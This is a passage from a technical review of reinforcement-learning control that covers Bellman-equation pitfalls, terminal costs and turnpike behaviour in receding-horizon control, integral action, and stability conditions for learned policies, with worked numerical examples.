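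Partial-episode bootstrapping relies on the learner's estimate of the value of the states at the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues note that this estimate is reliable only if the learner has explored enough, and they recommend varying the start states. If a system drifts after step N into states that no episode contained, the learner has no data from those states to correct its estimate. If the policy has memory, the estimate must also account for what the memory contains.

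An estimate can also be wrong in states that the learner has visited many times. The Bellman equation requires the value of each state to equal the cost of the best next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Many methods train a network to satisfy this equation, on the assumption that only the true value function does. In the example system without discounting, it becomes

P = 1 + 40P/(P + 10),

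which has two solutions, 31.3 and −0.32. The first gives the stable controller. The second gives a controller that multiplies the state by 2.07 at every step, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. A negative total cost is impossible here, but a network that learns only to make the two sides of the equation match has no way to rule it out.

The number of wrong solutions to the Bellman equation grows quickly with the size of the system. According to *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025), a typical linear system with n state variables has at least as many solutions as there are ways to choose n items from 2n, which means at least 6 for two variables and 252 for five. Only one of them makes the loop stable, and with discounting there may be none.

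An ordinary network trained on a problem with two state variables satisfied the equation almost exactly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. But it had learned an unstable solution, and the resulting controller drove the state away from the goal. The solution a network found depended strongly on its initial weights. Ordinary networks also produced unstable controllers for a simulated cart-pole and a drone, while networks built to be zero at the goal and positive everywhere else produced stable ones. On the drone, these networks had a cost of 8.6, compared with 362 for an earlier method that changes the discount factor on a schedule and uses a different special network.

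You et al. point out that methods which optimise the policy directly don't have to pick out the right solution in this way. PPO, one such method, estimates values but also compares them with the rewards it measures, so a value function that predicts negative costs would soon conflict with the data.

### A short horizon that trained more steadily

A learner can also do better when it looks less far ahead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026) trained controllers on a real airflow that tends to detach from a sloping surface. Every 6 milliseconds, the controller opens or closes the valves of three air jets. It receives the signal from one sensor on the surface, and its reward is +1 if the air at the sensor flows forward and −1 if it flows backward.

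The study compared a "finite-horizon" agent with an "infinite-horizon" one. The names describe how far ahead each agent counted rewards, and both trained on episodes of 1,000 steps, or 6 seconds. The finite-horizon agent credited each action with the sum of the next four rewards, which cover 24 milliseconds, about as long as the flow takes to respond to the jets. The infinite-horizon agent counted all the remaining rewards in the episode with a discount factor of 0.995, which gives an effective horizon of 200 steps, or 1.2 seconds. Its horizon was also finite, because it didn't estimate rewards beyond the end of the episode.

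The finite-horizon agent settled on how often to open the valves within about 20 episodes, or two minutes of airflow, while the infinite-horizon agent kept changing its policy throughout 500 episodes. Avdiiv and colleagues attribute this to the noise that unrelated later rewards add. If that noise is independent from step to step, the discounted sum contains about five times as much noise as the sum of four rewards.

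"Steadier" here describes the policy during training, not the airflow. In the last training episode, the infinite-horizon agent kept 90 percent of the sensor readings in a narrower range, which the paper presents as a sign that it was learning for the long term. After 100 training episodes, the finite-horizon agent ran for 100,000 steps, 100 times the length of an episode. It kept the air at the sensor flowing forward about one percentage point more of the time than the best fixed rhythm of jets. The infinite-horizon agent was not run for this long, so the experiment doesn't show which agent would hold up better after training.

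## Conditions on the end of the episode

A designer can put a condition on the episode's final state instead of lengthening the episode or changing the discount factor. The best plan for a fixed period with no restriction on its final state shows most clearly what such a condition has to achieve.

### What a long plan does near its end

The best plan for a long period usually brings the system to a particular steady state, keeps it close to that state most of the time and may let it leave shortly before the end. Control theorists call this the turnpike property. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2014) traces the name to a 1958 passage on economic growth that compares steady growth to a turnpike, or toll motorway, which is worth a detour on a long journey even if neither end lies on it.

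Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, define the turnpike property as an upper limit on the number of steps that an optimal plan spends more than a distance ε from the optimal steady state. This limit depends on ε but not on the plan's length or start state. The optimal steady state is the one with the lowest per-step objective value among those the system can hold.

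The proof sketch assumes strict dissipativity, which roughly means that time spent away from the best steady state has a net cost that the system can't fully recover later. If a plan leaves the system more than ε from that state for a total of K steps, it costs at least K times some positive amount more than staying there would, give or take a constant. But a plan that goes to the steady state and stays there has only a fixed extra cost, however long it lasts. The best plan can't cost more than this one, so its K can't grow with the length of the plan.

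Trélat and Zuazua prove a sharper version for smooth systems, under further conditions. For a plan of length T, the distance from the steady state at time t is at most

C₁(e^(−C₂t) + e^(−C₂(T−t))).

The first term covers the approach and the second covers the departure, which Faulwasser and Grüne call the leaving arc.

The main example is a fishery. The fish density x follows dx/dt = x(5 − x − u), where the fishing rate u is between 0 and 5. The cost per unit of time is x + 2u − 2xu, and a negative cost is a profit. The best steady state is x = 2.75 with u = 2.25, which earns 5.125 per unit of time. The best plan is to bring the density to 2.75, hold it there and then fish at the full rate until the end.

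Under these equations, the profit rate jumps to 14.75 when fishing at the full rate begins, then falls as the fish become scarcer. The best time to begin is 0.23 time units before the plan ends, because the profit rate then returns to 5.125 exactly at the end. By that point the density has fallen to 1.68, and the departure has earned 0.93 more than staying would have. If the boats carried on at the same rate, the fishery would start losing money about 0.3 time units later, and the stock would keep shrinking toward zero.

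### Why the plan leaves

The plan leaves the steady state because fish remaining at the end have no value in the objective. In optimal control theory, the adjoint measures how much the remaining cost changes per unit change in the state. It is zero at the end if the final state has no constraint or cost. At the fishery's steady state, an extra unit of fish is worth 1.27 because it allows larger catches later.

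Faulwasser and Grüne compare this fishery with two variants that have different objectives and end conditions. The values of an extra fish below follow from their equations:

| End condition | Steady density | Value of an extra fish at the steady state | How the plan ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 1.27 | Fishes the stock down |
| Terminal cost of −½x² | 3.64 | 1 | Lets the stock grow |
| Density must be 3 | 3.64 | 0 | Fishes the stock down to 3 |

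In the second row, the terminal cost values an extra fish at 3.64 at the steady density, much more than it is worth to a fishery that continues. In the last row, the steady state also has the lowest possible running cost, so the system leaves only because the constraint requires it. In general, a leaving arc occurs when the end condition doesn't match the steady state or its adjoint, so a terminal constraint can cause a departure as well as prevent one.

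The adjoint is zero at a goal that can be held without control effort, like the peg's, but holding the heater's goal takes power. If the objective sums the error in degrees and the power setting over time, the best plan holds the room at 20 °C, then switches the heater off about 15 minutes before the end and lets the room cool to 19.5 °C.

Unlike post-horizon drift, a leaving arc improves the score and happens during the episode, so a designer can see it in the training data. Longer episodes delay the arc but don't shorten it. A policy needs a clock or some other memory to copy the fishery's plan, because it has to fish at a rate of 2.25 for a long time and then at 5, starting from the same density.

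### Terminal constraints, sets and costs

Control theorists use three devices to make a short plan take account of what comes after it:

- A **terminal equality constraint** requires the system to be exactly at the goal at step N.
- A **terminal set** is a region around the goal that the system must have reached by step N. From every state in the region, some permitted action must keep the system in it.
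- A **terminal cost** F(x(N)) is a charge on the final state. It must be at least as large as the cost of everything that would follow under some safe controller.

The equality constraint is the simplest but also the most restrictive. Suppose the action in the example system, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), must stay between −1 and 1. A one-step plan can reach the goal only from states within 0.5 of it, and a three-step plan only from states within 0.875. If the constraint is instead a terminal set that extends 0.5 to either side of the goal, a one-step plan can reach that set from any state within 0.75 of the goal.

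An equality constraint can also lead to a policy that is hard for a network to learn. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl give an example with two state variables in which a three-step plan must end exactly at the goal. The constraint uses up two of the three actions. The resulting controller makes the goal stable, but at some states its action must change abruptly in response to a tiny change in the state. A network with a smooth output can only approximate such a jump.

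### Why re-planning becomes stable

With suitable end conditions, a re-planning controller is stable even though each of its plans is short. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl prove this by comparing each new plan with the unused part of the old one. Write ℓ(x, u) for the cost of a step and V(x) for the cost of the best N-step plan from x, including the terminal cost. The proof assumes the following:

- The model is exact, there are no disturbances, and the controller finds the best plan every time.
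- The dynamics and costs are continuous. At the goal, the zero action keeps the system there at no cost, and the terminal cost is zero.
- The permitted states and actions form a closed set that contains the goal and the zero action. The actions have limits, or else the cost of a plan grows without bound as its actions do.
- The cost of a step is at least some amount that increases with the distance from the goal.
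- The terminal set is closed and bounded, and at least one permitted N-step plan from the start state ends in it.
- From every state x in the terminal set, some permitted action u leads to a state x⁺ in the set with F(x⁺) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, u). This is the safe action.
- F(x) and V(x) are small when x is close to the goal. For V, this follows from the other assumptions if the goal lies inside the terminal set and not on its edge. With an equality constraint, the designer has to assume it separately.

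The argument then goes as follows:

1. At state x₀, the controller finds the best plan, u₀, u₁, …, with N actions. It leads through x₁, x₂ and so on to a final state x(N) in the terminal set, at a total cost of V(x₀).
2. The controller applies u₀, and the system moves to x₁.
3. One possible plan from x₁ is to use the remaining N − 1 actions of the old plan and then the safe action u at x(N). This plan is permitted because it also ends in the terminal set, at a state x⁺.
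4. Compared with the old plan, it saves ℓ(x₀, u₀) and F(x(N)) and adds ℓ(x(N), u) and F(x⁺). By the assumption about the safe action, the two additions together are no larger than F(x(N)).
5. The shifted plan therefore costs at most V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀). The best plan from x₁ can't cost more, so V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

The best cost therefore falls at every step until the system reaches the goal. It can't fall below zero, so the step costs must shrink to zero, and the distance from the goal shrinks with them. The bound on V also ensures that a system that starts close to the goal stays close to it. With an equality constraint, the safe action is the zero action, which holds the system at the goal at zero cost.

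The controller never has to carry out the safe action. The proof only needs such an action to exist.

### Passing through the goal at step N

A policy trained once does not re-plan, so requiring the system to be at the goal at step N does not ensure that it stays there. A cart, for example, can reach its target position at step N at any speed.

In the example system, the policy u = −1.1x − 0.0535 gives the closed loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.0535. From a start at x = 1, the state is 0.37 after five steps and zero after ten. If training episodes have ten steps, the policy satisfies the equality constraint. The state then continues to −0.35 at step 20 and settles at −0.535. A re-planning controller with this constraint would keep the state at zero, because its new plan at step 10 would be to stay there, which requires no control input.

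Applying the condition to several start states makes it stricter. From x = 2, the same policy ends the episode at 0.35, so it would fail. But a policy with a clock could reach the goal from every start and still do anything afterwards. In practice, training also tends to replace an exact condition with a penalty or a tolerance, which allows a loop that is still moving slowly at step N.

The condition therefore has to cover the whole state, including velocities and any memory the policy has, and it has to account for what the policy does next. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl call a region control invariant if, from each of its states, *some* permitted action keeps the system inside, and positive invariant for a closed loop if *the policy's own* action does. A re-planning controller needs only control invariance, but a policy trained once needs positive invariance. If its episode ends in a positive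 invariant region, the system will remain there at every later step.

Staying in the region doesn't guarantee that the system converges to the goal. For that, the terminal cost also has to fall under the policy's own action:

F(g(x, π(x))) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, π(x)) for every x in the region.

Summing this inequality over all steps after N shows that their total cost is at most F(x(N)). The cost of the episode plus F(x(N)) is therefore an upper bound on the policy's cost over an unlimited run. If the step cost also increases with the distance from the goal, as in the proof, the system must converge to the goal.

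A designer can look for violations without long simulations by running one step from many states in the region. For the policy above, suppose the region extends 0.1 to either side of the goal. From −0.1, the next state is −0.1435, which is outside the region, so one step is enough to find the violation. But passing at a sample of states doesn't prove that the whole region is safe. Despite its name, Song and colleagues' "soft terminal constraint" is a condition on the equilibrium of the closed loop, not on where an episode ends.

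### How large the terminal cost has to be

Suppose a re-planning controller for the example system looks only one step ahead and adds a terminal cost of w times the square of the next state. It minimises

x² + 10u² + w(2x + u)²,

and the best action is u = −Kx with gain

K = 2w/(10 + w).

The closed loop multiplies the state by 20/(10 + w) at each step, so it is stable only if w is above 10:

| Terminal weight w | Gain | State multiplied by |
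|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 31.3 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0 |

At w = 31.3, the terminal cost equals the lowest possible total cost of all later steps, and a one-step plan gives the same gain as an infinite horizon. This is also the smallest weight that satisfies the assumption about the safe action. The assumption is stricter than necessary here, because any weight above 10 makes the loop stable. The last row corresponds to an equality constraint, which takes the state to zero in one step, but the total cost from x = 1 is 41 instead of 31.3.

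A terminal cost also helps a policy with a single fixed gain. With three-step episodes and no terminal cost, the best gain was 0.10, which is unstable. With a terminal weight of 31.3, the best gain is 1.52 for episodes of any length. The original objective penalizes the states at steps 0, 1 and 2 but omits the final state. A weight of 1 penalizes that state like the others, which is enough to fix this example. It raises the best gain for three-step episodes to 1.43, and gradient descent from K = 0 with small steps now reaches it.

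In *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative receding horizon linear quadratic control by terminal costs*, Zanon and Grüne (2026) calculate, for linear systems with quadratic costs, how large the terminal cost must be to stabilise a re-planning controller with a sufficiently long horizon. They write that their result justifies the folklore that a large enough terminal cost stabilises such a controller.

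One of their examples also has a state that doubles at every step, but the cost is u² alone. Without a terminal cost, the best plan of any length is to do nothing. Any positive terminal weight changes this once the plan is long enough, because the state grows so much that even a small weight on its final value adds a large cost. With a weight of 0.0001, the loop is stable from N = 8.

### A learned value function as terminal cost

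The exact terminal cost is the infinite-horizon value function. Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018) point out in *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* that a re-planning controller with this terminal cost reproduces the solution of the full problem. A designer rarely knows the value function, but a learner can estimate it, as in partial-episode bootstrapping.

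A constant error in the estimate does not affect which plan is chosen, because it changes the cost of every plan by the same amount, but an error in the curvature changes the gain. In the example system, a value function learned with a discount factor of 0.25 gives a weight w of 6.8, which is too low for a one-step plan to stabilize the system. A two-step plan with the same terminal cost is stable and multiplies the state by 0.73 at each time step. Each step added to the plan multiplies the effect of a small error in w by about 0.23.

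A longer plan doesn't correct every error. In the example system, it leads to the stable gain only if the terminal weight is above −0.32, the second solution of the Bellman equation. At −0.5, a four-step plan has no minimum because the estimated total cost keeps falling as the final state gets larger. A network can predict such negative costs, especially in states it hasn't been trained on. The optimiser also chooses where the plan ends, so it tends to select states whose future cost the network underestimates.

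An error in the terminal cost's slope at the goal moves the equilibrium. If the terminal cost is 31.3x² + x instead of 31.3x², a one-step controller settles at −0.023 and a five-step controller at −0.0013. According to Zanon and Grüne, in linear-quadratic problems the curvature determines whether the loop is stable, and the slope determines which steady state a stable loop reaches. With the wrong slope, a system that starts at the best steady state leaves it immediately.

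### Planning without end conditions

Engineers often leave out end conditions. *Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons: the conditions can be hard to design, they needlessly reduce the set of states from which the controller works, and they require more computation.

Without conditions on the end of the episode, theory generally guarantees only that a re-planning controller reaches a neighbourhood of the best steady state. This neighbourhood shrinks as the horizon gets longer. Schwenkel and colleagues extend this result to systems with bounded disturbances. They also prove that the long-run average cost exceeds that of the best steady state by at most an amount that vanishes as the horizon grows. Their assumptions include strict dissipativity, a steady state away from the limits on states and actions,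 and the ability to reach that state quickly and steer freely near it.

The leaving arc is the reason for the remaining error. A re-planning controller never carries out the end of a plan, but the intention to leave at the end slightly changes the first action. Suppose the cost in the example system is (x − 1)² + 10u². Holding the state at x takes an action of −x, so the best compromise between error and effort is x = 0.09. A controller without end conditions settles elsewhere:

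| Horizon N | Settles at | Distance from the best steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Each step added to the horizon roughly halves the distance. The error disappears in the original version of the example, where the goal is zero and holding it takes no control effort.

A system can also keep moving inside the neighbourhood. Zanon and Grüne return to their example in which the cost depends only on the action, and now require the state to stay between −1 and 1. With a five-step plan and no terminal cost, the controller does nothing while the state is within 1/16 of zero, because the state can double four times without exceeding the limit. The goal is therefore unstable, and only the limit keeps the system near it. In their simulations, a terminal weight of 0.0001 brought the state almost exactly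 to zero once the horizon was longer than eight steps.

If the loop is already stable, a simpler correction can remove the offset: a linear terminal cost with the same slope as the true value function at the best steady state. The designer can find that slope by solving for the best steady state and its adjoint, without computing the whole value function. In the example with the target at 1, adding a terminal cost of 1.82x(N) makes the controller settle exactly at the best steady state for every horizon of N = 4 or longer. In the first fishery, the equivalent is a payment of 1.27 for each unit of fish left at the end, which makes it unprofitable to fish the stock down from its steady level.

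Breiten and Pfeiffer analyse this correction for a broad class of linear-quadratic problems, including systems that vary in space as well as time. They prove that the difference between the re-planning controller's trajectory and the optimal one shrinks exponentially as the prediction horizon grows. For a policy trained once, the same correction removes the incentive to leave the goal before the episode ends, but the return still excludes anything the policy does after step N.

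## Making the goal a stable equilibrium

A designer can also put conditions on the closed loop itself. The return leaves out everything after step N, but whether a state is an equilibrium depends only on the system and the policy, not on the length of the training run. The goal has to be an equilibrium, and it has to attract the states around it. A loop can have either property without the other. Take a system with a constant push of 0.1, whose goal is x = 0:

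x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + 0.1

Holding x at zero takes an action of −0.1.

| Policy | Equilibrium | Deviation multiplied by | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.4x | 0.2 | 0.5 | Settles quickly in the wrong place |
| u = −0.1 + 0.2x | 0 | 1.1 | Leaves the goal after any disturbance |
| u = −0.1 − 0.4x | 0 | 0.5 | Returns to the goal |

The last policy works only because its designer knew the size of the push. If the push rises to 0.3, the system settles at 0.4.

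### Integral action

Integral action finds the holding action without knowing the push. The controller keeps a running sum z of the errors, z(k+1) = z(k) + x(k), and acts on it as well as on the current error:

u = −0.4x − 0.1z

While x is above zero, z grows and the action becomes more negative. The loop can settle only when z stops changing, which requires x = 0. If x and z start at zero, the push first moves x to 0.165, but from step 12 on, x stays within 0.01 of zero. The sum z settles at 1, so −0.1z supplies exactly the action needed to hold x at zero. If the push rises to 0.3, z settles at 3 and x still returns to zero.

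The sum moves the resting point but doesn't guarantee its stability. In this example, the coefficient on z has to be between 0 and 0.5 for the resting point to be stable. At 0.6, x = 0 is still the only resting point, but deviations oscillate and grow by about 5 percent per step.

Small changes to the sum can bring the offset back. If the controller shrinks z by 10 percent at every step before adding the new error, the system rests at 0.067. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a paper on holding hot plasma in shape with magnets, gives the policy the average past error instead of the sum. The average stays in the range seen in training however long the run lasts. But at rest it equals the current error, so it can stop changing while an error remains. In the example, the system rests at 0.167 with the average, compared with 0.2 with neither the average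 nor the sum.

Integral action removes the measured error, which may differ from the true error. If a sensor reads 0.05 too high, the system settles 0.05 below the goal.

### The equilibrium theorem

Song and colleagues extend the argument to nonlinear systems with a neural network as the policy. Let e be the current errors, s the accumulated errors and π(e, s) the action. The core of their proof is short:

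1. At a steady state, neither the errors nor the action change.
2. The action changes at the rate (∂π/∂e)(de/dt) + (∂π/∂s)e. Since de/dt is zero, (∂π/∂s)e must also be zero.
3. If e = 0 is the only solution of that equation, the system can rest only at the goal.

By the theorem, the loop has exactly one equilibrium, at the goal. The theorem assumes that the loop contracts in a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its states). It also assumes that ∂π/∂s has full rank, which makes e = 0 the only solution in step 3. The proof also needs a policy that can produce the action that holds the system at the goal.

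The whole loop, including the accumulated errors, has to be contracting. This ensures that there is at most one equilibrium and that trajectories approach it. The loop in the example with a coefficient of 0.6 is not contracting, so the system never reaches the goal even though the goal is an equilibrium.

Full rank is impossible if the policy has fewer actions than errors. Suppose one heater warms two rooms, one of which is always a degree warmer than the other, and both should be at 20 °C. A controller that accumulates each room's error over time can settle with one room at 20.5 °C and the other at 19.5 °C. The two accumulated errors then grow forever in opposite directions. A linear controller doesn't react, because their sum stays the same. A neural network might react once its inputs are far outside their training range, and the temperatures would then start to drift.

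The policy may also be too weak to hold the system at the goal. In the example, this happens if −0.05 tanh(2z) replaces −0.1z, where tanh is a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. The response to small values of z is nearly the same as before, but it can never exceed 0.05, half of what the push requires. The system settles at 0.1 and z grows by 0.1 at every step, so the loop has no equilibrium. The full-rank premise still holds at every state because the slope of tanh is never zero.

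Windup is a related problem that occurs when something temporarily stops the system from responding. If an obstacle holds x at 0.5 for 50 steps, z reaches 25, but z must be 1 at rest. The errors after the release must therefore add up to −24, which requires a large overshoot.

### How learned policies use the accumulated error

In the peg experiment, Song and colleagues added the accumulated errors to the policy's inputs without enforcing the other premises. The return rose from about −1000 to about −100 with three network sizes, from 16 to 64 units per layer. A return of −1000 over 4,000 steps is an average penalty of 0.25 per step, about the same as the penalty for a constant offset of a quarter of a unit. But adding this input isn't enough by itself, because the policies that later drifted or oscillated in longer runs all had it.

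It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from moving the equilibrium. Song and colleagues note that the accumulated error also gives the policy new information. A policy that receives only the current error can't tell where the target is or how stiff the surface is, and the accumulated error partly reveals both. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving another policy the target and the stiffness directly. If its return also rose to −100, information would explain most of the gain.

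A policy can learn to use the accumulated error in simulation but fail to do so elsewhere. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a drone whose policy received accumulated roll and pitch errors among its inputs. The drone had no consistent steady error in the simulator, but in real flights it consistently settled away from the requested angles. The researchers tried a pure sum of the errors, a slowly decaying sum, a separate integrator with learned coefficients, different rewards and training with added disturbances. Some of these reduced the offset, but none removed it.

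They suggest that errors were larger in the field than in training, so the network's tanh functions levelled off before the accumulated error had enough effect. Their analysis also found that, near level flight, the policy's response to accumulated errors was about a tenth as strong as a conventional autopilot's and had the opposite sign. Further out, the response changed direction. A smooth curve has zero slope where it changes direction, so the policy violates the full-rank premise.

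Estimating the offset and shifting the requested angle by the same amount did work. An outer control loop could do this automatically with its own integrator. According to the paper, one reason to keep integral action out of the fast inner loop is that it would make the aircraft less tolerant of delays and slower to respond.

The accumulator can also go at the network's output. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, give the network two outputs for each actuator. The program adds the first output to a running sum of the second and sends the total to the actuator. When the total exceeds the actuator's limit, the program reduces the running sum to prevent windup. An extra penalty on both outputs, which fades out during training, encourages the policy to supply the steady part of the action through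 the running sum.

On an electric drive and a grid-connected power inverter, this design reduced the steady error by up to 52 percent compared with a standard learner. A small error can remain because the loop settles when the network's second output is zero, and the network may output zero while the error is still nonzero. A classical integrator avoids this by summing the measured error itself.

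### Rewards that leave the resting point open

Some steady errors persist because the reward hardly penalises them. The drone's reward was at its maximum for any roll or pitch error up to 3 degrees. The standard reward in the tokamak paper was at its maximum for shape errors up to 0.005, or half a centimetre if the unit is the metre. When the task was only to hold a fixed plasma shape, policies trained with this reward had an average shape error of 0.57 centimetres. With no tolerance and a steeper reward, the error fell to 0.20 centimetres.

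But a strict reward can make the goal harder to find. In a task that required a new plasma shape, training with the strict reward from the start did not produce an effective policy. Introducing it in a second phase of training worked, and reduced the position error it targeted by 57 percent.

Squared penalties have a similar weakness, because an error of 0.01 gives a penalty of only 0.0001. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) adds a penalty on the accumulated error to the reward and leaves the network unchanged. An error of 0.01 that lasts 1,000 steps then counts as 10. This penalizes a lasting offset heavily but doesn't rule it out. Unless the policy also takes the accumulated error as an input, its resting point still depends on the network producing the right holding action. The learner could also reduce the accumulated error by overshooting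 the goal.

### Fixing the holding action

A designer with a simulator can penalise motion at the goal directly. The training program places the system at the goal, applies the policy for one step and adds the squared distance moved to the training loss. For a policy u = a − 0.4x in the example with the push, that distance is |0.1 + a|, which is zero only at a = −0.1, regardless of episode length.

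The remaining motion at the goal has to be small relative to how strongly the closed loop corrects deviations. If the system moves by 0.001 in one step from the goal and each step multiplies deviations by λ, it settles at a distance of 0.001/(1 − λ) from the goal. That distance is 0.002 if λ is 0.5, but 1 if λ is 0.999.

The network's structure can remove the motion exactly. Let n(x) be any network, x* the goal and u* the action that holds it, and use the policy

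π(x) = u* + n(x) − n(x*).

At the goal, the last two terms cancel, so the policy outputs u* whatever the weights are. Izzo and colleagues put the exact hovering action into their quadcopter's training data, but a small offset remained because a network only approximates its data. The subtraction leaves no offset if u* is correct.

That requires knowing u*. For the peg's sideways position, u* is the target position. For the contact force, the peg has to press in to a depth equal to the target force divided by the stiffness. For a force of 1, that depth is 1 on the softest surface and 0.03 on the stiffest. The stiffness isn't available to the policy, so a fixed holding action can't replace the accumulated error for the contact force.

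### Constraining the policy's slope

To make the equilibrium attract, a designer can restrict how the policy responds to its inputs. For the peg's sideways motion, let p be the change in the action per unit of current error and q the change per unit of accumulated error. Small deviations grow or shrink at the rates r that solve

0.0437r² + (1 + p)r + q = 0.

Both rates have negative real parts exactly when p is above −1 and q is above 0. In *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning*, Song and colleagues give conditions of the same form for more general systems:

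pR + Λ < −α and qR < −α

Here Λ is the rate at which a deviation changes without control, R is the effect of the action on it, and α is a positive margin. If the system is stable without the policy, p and q only need to have the opposite sign to R, with some margin.

For systems with several state variables, the method changes coordinates at every step so that each part of the system can affect only the parts below it. A separate network controls each part. If every part is stable by itself and the influences between parts are bounded, the whole system is stable.

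The constrained version of PPO enforces the signs through the networks' weights. In a tanh network whose weights are all positive, raising any input raises the output. The program multiplies the output by −1 when R is positive and otherwise leaves PPO unchanged. Because the constraint is built into the weights, it holds even in states that never came up in training, which is its main advantage over a penalty.

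The margin disappears when the tanh functions level off, because their slopes approach zero. The derivation also treats the slopes as nearly constant. If they vary quickly, deviations can grow even though the rates are negative at every moment, just as a child can pump a swing that would otherwise come to rest.

The sign conditions also set no upper limit on the response, although a controller that acts at intervals needs one. A network with positive weights can exceed the limit of 0.29 calculated earlier for the stiffest surface. The constraint therefore does not rule out large errors, even though none occurred in the constrained policies' tests.

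Song and colleagues computed the constraint from a nominal model with parameters from the training range, so in the tests on altered tasks the model was wrong by as much as the parameters had changed. Even so, the constrained policy's largest reported force errors were about 0.14, far below those of ordinary PPO. This was a mild test of the need for a model, though, because doubling the stiffness or changing a time constant by half doesn't reverse the direction in which an action pushes the peg, and the required signs stay largely the same.

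The constrained version became unstable in training too when the policy and the value network, which estimates future reward, both had 512 units per layer. When Song and colleagues cut the value network to 32 units per layer, the constrained version learned the task again, but ordinary PPO still failed.

For robots that already have a controller that makes the hand respond in a known way, the designer can compute the constraint from that controller's settings and a model of the robot, without modelling its surroundings. Song and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm that had to slide open a lid, insert a peg into a slot and push an obstacle aside. Of the four methods they compared, only the one with a constrained policy learned the task. Without the constraint, the same two-level method learned unstable trajectories that passed by the goal.

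### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. This number decreases along every trajectory, like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The designer has to specify the equilibrium in advance, which a contraction condition does not require.

The value function can serve as a Lyapunov function, because the total future cost falls as the system incurs it. You and colleagues use this to exclude the unstable solutions of the Bellman equation. Their network computes

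V(x) = h(x)ᵀh(x) + ε|x − x*|²,

where h(x) is the output of layers that return zero at the goal and ε is a small positive number. V is therefore zero at the goal and positive elsewhere for any weights. They prove that if such a V solves the undiscounted continuous-time equation, the resulting policy is stable. If every other combination of state and action has a positive cost, the system also converges to the goal.

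This structure also helps make the goal an equilibrium. V has its minimum at the goal, so its slope there is zero, and the formula for the best action then gives an action of zero. If holding the system at the goal requires a nonzero action, the designer has to measure actions relative to that holding action, and therefore has to know it.

Fixing V at a few places is less reliable. In an example with two state variables, You et al. require V to equal 2.41 on a circle of radius 1 around the goal. The stable solution, 2.41|x|², meets this condition, but so does −0.41|x|² + 2.83, which gives an unstable controller.

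Besides the drone test, You and colleagues compared this network with the same older method on a cart-pole and a linear system. The network's final cost was 6.98 on the cart-pole and 0.87 on the linear system, compared with 10.28 and 4.38 for the older method. These results support the approach, but the theorem assumes an exact solution and training produces an approximate one. V is certain to fall only where the error in the equation is smaller than the cost of the current state and action. With a cost of x² + u² and an error of 0.01, V must fall wherever the system is more than 0.1 from the goal. V may not fall closer to the goal, so the designer should also check the eigenvalues there.

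Other methods learn a separate Lyapunov function and check it on data. Song and colleagues argue that this works better in ordinary control than in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes while the method is still learning the function. Researchers lack a theory of how exploring for reward affects the function's accuracy in new states.

A check at sampled states also has to cover the states between them. If the one-step change in V can vary by at most L per unit of distance, a decrease of more than Lr at one state guarantees a decrease everywhere within r of it. But the number of samples grows quickly with the number of state variables. A grid with 200 values per variable has 200 points for one variable and 1.6 billion for four.

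### Scoring the long run

Average reward seems to remove the training horizon from the objective. It is the limit of

(r₀ + r₁ + … + r(T−1))/T

as T grows without bound, so rewards from any finite period at the start have no effect on it. In the earlier example of a slow departure, where the error after k steps is 1 − 0.99999ᵏ, the average error is 0.02 over the first 4,000 steps, 0.37 over 100,000 and 0.90 over a million. The long-run average is 1, which correctly identifies the policy as bad. But a learner that estimates it from 4,000 steps gets 0.02.

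A policy can also earn a high average reward without bringing the system to rest. A state that swings smoothly 0.1 to either side of the goal has an average error of 0.064, which is better than resting 0.1 away. A policy that makes the goal an unstable equilibrium still gets a perfect average if the system starts exactly at the goal and nothing disturbs it.

The average depends on the steady-state distribution, which is how often the system visits each state in the long run. When training never resets the system, researchers usually assume that a unique one exists. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) proves that episodic training has one under any policy if episodes have a finite average length and each new start is independent of how the last episode ended. The probability of each state is 1 divided by the average time between visits to it. If episode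 lengths vary enough, the training process also converges to this distribution.

But Huang's distribution describes an endless series of episodes, including the resets. If every episode has N steps, the long-run average reward is the expected undiscounted return divided by N. Maximising this average is therefore the same as maximising the return, and a policy loses no reward by leaving the goal after step N.

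A designer can also define a goal set and score whether the system reaches it and stays, which suits tasks where any state within a tolerance is good enough. If the system must reach the set by a deadline and never leave, a finite run can show that a policy fails but not that it succeeds. If the system only has to stay in the set from some unspecified time onwards, a finite run can't show failure either, because a system outside the set might still return for good.

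In practice, the learner needs a finite substitute, such as one point for every step in the set. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that leaves after 1,000 steps loses only about 0.004 percent of the possible score. A policy that ends its episodes in a positive invariant set, as described in the previous section, would stay there, but you can't tell from the points whether the set has that property.

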